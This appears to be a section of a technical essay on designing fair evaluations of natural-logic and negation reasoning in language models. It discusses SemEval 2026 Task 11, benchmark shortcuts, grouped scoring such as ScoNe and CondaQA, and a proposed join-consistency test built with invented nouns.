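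### When does the training data determine the answer?

A failure on new combinations counts against a model only if the training set was fair in Geiger and colleagues' sense, meaning that a simple lookup program could learn the task from it. They illustrate the idea with eight small formulas. Each consists of a truth value, an arrow for "if … then", either ¬ ("not") or ε (which leaves the value after it unchanged), and a second truth value.

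| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | T ⇒ ¬T |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T ⇒ εT |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F ⇒ ¬F |
| F ⇒ εT | F ⇒ εF |

The lookup program records the value of every part of each training formula. To evaluate T ⇒ ¬T, it first looks up ¬T, which it recorded as F from the third training formula. It then looks up T ⇒ F, which it recorded from the first. The other test formulas work the same way. If we removed the third training formula, the data would no longer include ¬ applied to T and so would not determine the answer.

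The same standard applies to natural logic. If premises and hypotheses can each use *every*, *not every*, *some* or *no*, there are 16 possible premise-hypothesis pairs of quantifiers. A fair training set has to include examples of each quantifier pair with every relation it can take as input, and of every two relations that the test will join. It can still leave out most sentences, so the test can be hard but possible.

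*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* argues that this standard is too strict. In one test from COGS, a model translates sentences into logical formulas. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in the training data, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but as subjects in the test, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". The lookup program can't solve this because it has never seen a subject of that kind. English speakers can, and it seems reasonable to want the same from a model. Transformers did better on this test after the researchers added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data. Poor results may therefore come from too little variety in the training data, even when the network can generalise in this way.

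It makes sense to report results on both fair and unfair tests, because failing a fair test is more informative than failing an unfair one, and the reverse is true of passing.

It is hard to show that a test is fair to a large language model, because few people outside the company that trained it know what was in the training data. One solution is to use invented nouns and put every fact about them in the prompt. The model then needs to know only ordinary words such as *every* and *nothing*.

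### Separating validity from belief

People and language models are more likely to accept an argument when its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call the content effect. This matters here because natural logic's rules for combining relations don't depend on whether a sentence is true.

SemEval, a yearly set of competitions in language processing, devoted Task 11 in 2026 to the content effect. The basic task is to decide whether an English syllogism is valid. In one example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them. Other versions add irrelevant premises or use eleven more languages.

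The 960 training syllogisms fall into four groups of nearly equal size: valid and believable, valid and unbelievable, invalid and believable, and invalid and unbelievable. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, took a majority vote of five classifiers built from Llama 4 and Qwen3 models. They also tried Z3, the automatic solver, both alone and as a tiebreaker when the vote was three to two:

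| System | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 95.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% | 91.9% |
| Vote with Z3 as tiebreaker | 95.6% | 93.8% | 94.5% | 93.5% |
| Z3 alone | 50.5% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 97.2% |

The tiebreaker helped most on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, where we would expect belief to cause the most errors. But the majority vote's bigger weakness was accepting invalid arguments in general, since believability made a difference of less than two points.

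Z3 did badly on its own because a language model first had to extract the structure of each argument. A mistake at that stage usually makes a valid argument invalid, but rarely makes an invalid one valid.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a model with only 4 billion parameters. On 500 of the training syllogisms, it got 84% right by answering directly and 96% when it translated each sentence into logic and an automatic prover did the deduction. When the model had to judge the translated syllogisms itself, accuracy fell to 79%. For a model of this size, deduction was evidently harder than translation.

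The system in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) got a perfect score on the basic task. It identifies the form of each syllogism and looks it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. This is a good example of learned components and explicit rules working together, but it shows only part of what natural logic requires. The premises and conclusion share the same terms, so the task doesn't test whether a system can relate *turtle* to *reptile*.

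The competition's main score is also less informative than it looks:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect averages differences in accuracy between the four groups. Half of it compares believable with unbelievable arguments, and the other half compares valid with invalid ones. Z3 by itself had a content effect of 26 points, although it has no information about what the words mean. Nearly all of this effect came from Z3 rejecting valid arguments.

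The test set has only 191 syllogisms, about 48 in each group, so chance errors can change a score a lot. A system with one wrong answer has an accuracy of 99.5% and a content effect of about 1, which reduces its score from 100 to about 58. Kartáč and colleagues calculated that a system with 98% accuracy and no bias would still show a content effect of about 2.3 by chance. Only four entries had a content effect clearly larger than chance would produce.

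Their own system scored 39.08 on the official test, and when they resampled the test items, the 95% range was roughly 27 to 43. In *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) trained small models on logical notations and scored 27.80, which is inside that range. The four accuracies are much more informative than the combined score.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) supports the idea that belief interferes with judgments of validity. It reports that the way a model's internal vectors represent validity and plausibility predicts the size of its content effect. Changing the vectors to separate the two concepts reduced the effect and improved accuracy.

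### Shortcuts that a test must exclude

Content effects show that a model can use information that should make no difference to the answer. Other shortcuts come from the test itself:

| Shortcut | How to exclude it |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis alone suggests the label | Use each hypothesis equally often with each label |
| The more common word is usually the more general one | Include pairs like *dog* and *mammal*, where the specific word is more common |
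| The hypothesis is familiar or believable | Cross validity with believability, or use invented words |
| The number of negations gives the label | Vary what each negation applies to |
| "Yes" is right more often than "no" | Balance the answers and report accuracy for each |
| The model saw the items in training | Generate new items and compare the scores |

In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found that a classifier could label about 67% of SNLI correctly without seeing the premises. Crowd workers had often written contradictions by adding words such as *nobody*, so the hypothesis alone often indicated the label.

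In 2023, Nick McKenna and colleagues found two shortcuts in large language models. The models were more likely to report an entailment if the hypothesis had probably appeared in their training data, whatever the premise was, or if the hypothesis used a more common word than the premise. The SemEval results suggest that believability still affects newer models, but a direct comparison would be needed to establish whether it affects them less than earlier ones.

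Artificial data can have shortcuts too. In Geiger and colleagues' data, a non-neutral sentence pair is a contradiction if it contains an odd number of negative words and an entailment otherwise, so a network could separate those two labels by counting negative words.

Removing a negation from examples in ordinary NLI datasets often leaves the label unchanged, according to analyses cited in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025). A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a system can work out the effect of *not*.

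Contamination, where a model has seen test items during training, is a growing problem for older tests. FraCaS has been public since 1996, and SemEval has already put its 2026 test data online. If a test was generated from a grammar, new items from that grammar can reveal contamination, because a model that memorised the published items will do worse on the new ones. Geiger and colleagues' grammar can produce more than 10²⁶ examples, enough to supply new items for every evaluation.

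### Why related items should share a score

Suppose a model judges every noun pair in MoNLI correctly but completely ignores *not*. It gets all 1,476 plain pairs right and all 1,202 negated ones wrong, so its accuracy is:

1,476 / (1,476 + 1,202) = 1,476 / 2,678 ≈ 55%

The model cannot handle negation, although its result suggests a slight grasp of the task. It would score 0% if each item came in a plain and a negated version and a model earned a point only for getting both right.

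The four questions about regions have the same problem. On a balanced set of the seven relations, a model that always answers "yes" gets 20 of every 28 questions right, or 71%. But it gets all four right only for independent pairs, so it identifies just one of the seven relations.

For this reason, ScoNe, which Jingyuan She, Potts, Bowman and Atticus Geiger released in 2023, groups its items into sets of six versions of an inference, each with up to two negations that may or may not affect the replaced word. The sentences below follow this design, with *flower* replaced by *plant* in the hypothesis. The last three columns each show whether a simple strategy gets the right answer.

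| Premise | Correct label | Ignore *not* | Reverse if there is any *not* | Reverse if the number of *not*s is odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child is holding a flower | entailment | right | right | right |
| The child, who is not tall, is holding a flower | entailment | right | wrong | wrong |
| The child is not holding a flower | neutral | wrong | right | right |
| The child, who is not tall and not shy, is holding a flower | entailment | right | wrong | right |
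| It is not true that the child is not holding a flower | entailment | right | wrong | right |
| The child, who is not tall, is not holding a flower | neutral | wrong | right | wrong |

Two of these strategies get four of the six right, but none gets all six. A model needs to work out what each *not* applies to.

In the original experiments, two BERT-like models solved ScoNe after fine-tuning. OpenAI's InstructGPT models mostly failed when given examples in the prompt, but succeeded when completing a short story that required the same reasoning. A poor score can be due to the question's format, so a test should use more than one format.

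CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions about passages with negation, shows how much grouped scoring can change the results. Crowd workers edited each passage in three ways: they paraphrased the negation, changed what it applied to, or removed it. A model passes a group if it answers the same question correctly for the original passage and all three edits. Rezaei and Blanco list these scores:

| Model | Accuracy | Whole groups correct |
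|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4% | 3.4% |
| BERT-base with extra training on negation | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1% | 13.6% |
| UnifiedQA-v2, 3 billion parameters | 73.3% | 42.2% |

The extra training in the second row raised accuracy slightly but lowered the share of groups in which every answer was correct. These models are small and older, so the table is useful for comparing scoring methods but of little use for judging the best models of 2026.

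Under grouped scoring, one wrong label makes a system that answers correctly fail the whole group. If 2% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a perfect system would pass only 0.98⁶ ≈ 89% of groups of six. Label errors are common enough to matter. Kartáč and colleagues examined their system's 21 mistakes on the SemEval validation data and found that wrong labels explained ten. Another nine depended on how to interpret the wording or which kind of logic to apply, and only two were clear mistakes.

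### Results from current models

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models, most of them open, on 14,320 questions about words like *must*, *probably* and *might*. These words form a chain much like *every*, *most* and *some*, since "she must be at the party" supports "she is probably at the party", which supports "she might be at the party".

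Many models were strongly biased toward "yes" or "no", so the researchers scored each model by its accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct or on questions where "no" is correct, whichever was lower. A model that always outputs "yes" gets 0. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance by this measure.

Accuracy also differed by up to 64 points depending on how a negation was worded, as in "Is it incorrect that …?" and "Is it not correct that …?" Part of the gap may come from English, because the second form can sound like a request for agreement, and a person might answer it either way. A fair comparison would test people on the same wording.

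Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Four open models of this kind were nearly perfect when formal logic and everyday judgment agreed, but tended to follow formal logic when the two disagreed. For example, they accepted the inference from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" to "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", which is valid in classical logic but which most people reject.

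Anyone testing natural logic has to decide whether to score it against everyday judgment or formal logic. MacCartney rejected the classical treatment of *if*, so his system would match everyday judgment here. But natural logic can also agree with formal logic against everyday judgment. Another item in the study goes from "You are obliged to tell the truth" to "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie". *Tell the truth* entails *tell the truth or lie*, so if *obliged to* is upward monotone, the inference is valid in natural logic, although most people find the conclusion absurd.

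None of these results comes from the strongest commercial models of late 2026, and there seem to be no published scores for those models on FraCaS, MED, the semantic fragments, Yanaka and colleagues' splits or ScoNe. Single items from these tests would probably be too easy to distinguish between the models, because a 4-billion-parameter model combined with a prover already gets about 95% on SemEval's syllogisms. Testing whole groups of items, longer chains and relations such as cover would be more informative.

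### A test of join consistency

The following test uses three invented nouns, *dax*, *wug* and *fep*, so a model can't rely on familiar words. The prompt says that each noun applies to some things but not to everything, and then gives two facts. In one version, the facts are:

- Nothing is both a dax and a wug, and some things are neither.
- Everything is either a wug or a fep, and nothing is both.

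In three separate conversations with the same facts, the model judges how dax is related to wug, how wug is related to fep, and how dax is related to fep. Each prompt defines the seven relations, and the model chooses one or answers "not determined". Here the correct answers are alternation, negation and forward entailment, in that order.

Changing the facts gives six versions:

| Dax to wug | Wug to fep | Permitted relations of dax to fep | Correct answer |
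|---|---|---|---|
| alternation | negation | forward entailment | forward entailment |
| alternation | alternation | all except negation and cover | not determined |
| alternation | cover | forward entailment | forward entailment |
| cover | negation | reverse entailment | reverse entailment |
| cover | alternation | reverse entailment | reverse entailment |
| cover | cover | all except negation and alternation | not determined |

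A model passes a version if all three judgments are correct, and it passes the group if it passes all six versions. The two versions with no determined answer are needed because, without them, a model could get every third judgment right from the first fact alone, by answering forward entailment for alternation and reverse entailment for cover. Answering "independence" in those two versions is also wrong, because independence is a definite relation that the facts don't establish.

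A second score can show whether a failure comes from reading the facts or from joining them, by checking whether the model's third answer is the correct join of its first two. Suppose a model overlooks "some things are neither" in the first version and answers negation for dax and wug. If it then answers negation for wug and fep, and equivalence for dax and fep, it fails the version but joins its own answers correctly. This score should count only cases where the first two answers have a definite join. Otherwise, a model that always answered "independence" would get a perfect score.

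The same test can use real words, such as *vertebrate*, *nonmammal* and *mammal*, with no facts in the prompt. The correct answers are cover for *vertebrate* and *nonmammal*, negation for *nonmammal* and *mammal*, and reverse entailment for *vertebrate* and *mammal*. The model has to produce all three from what it has learned about the words.
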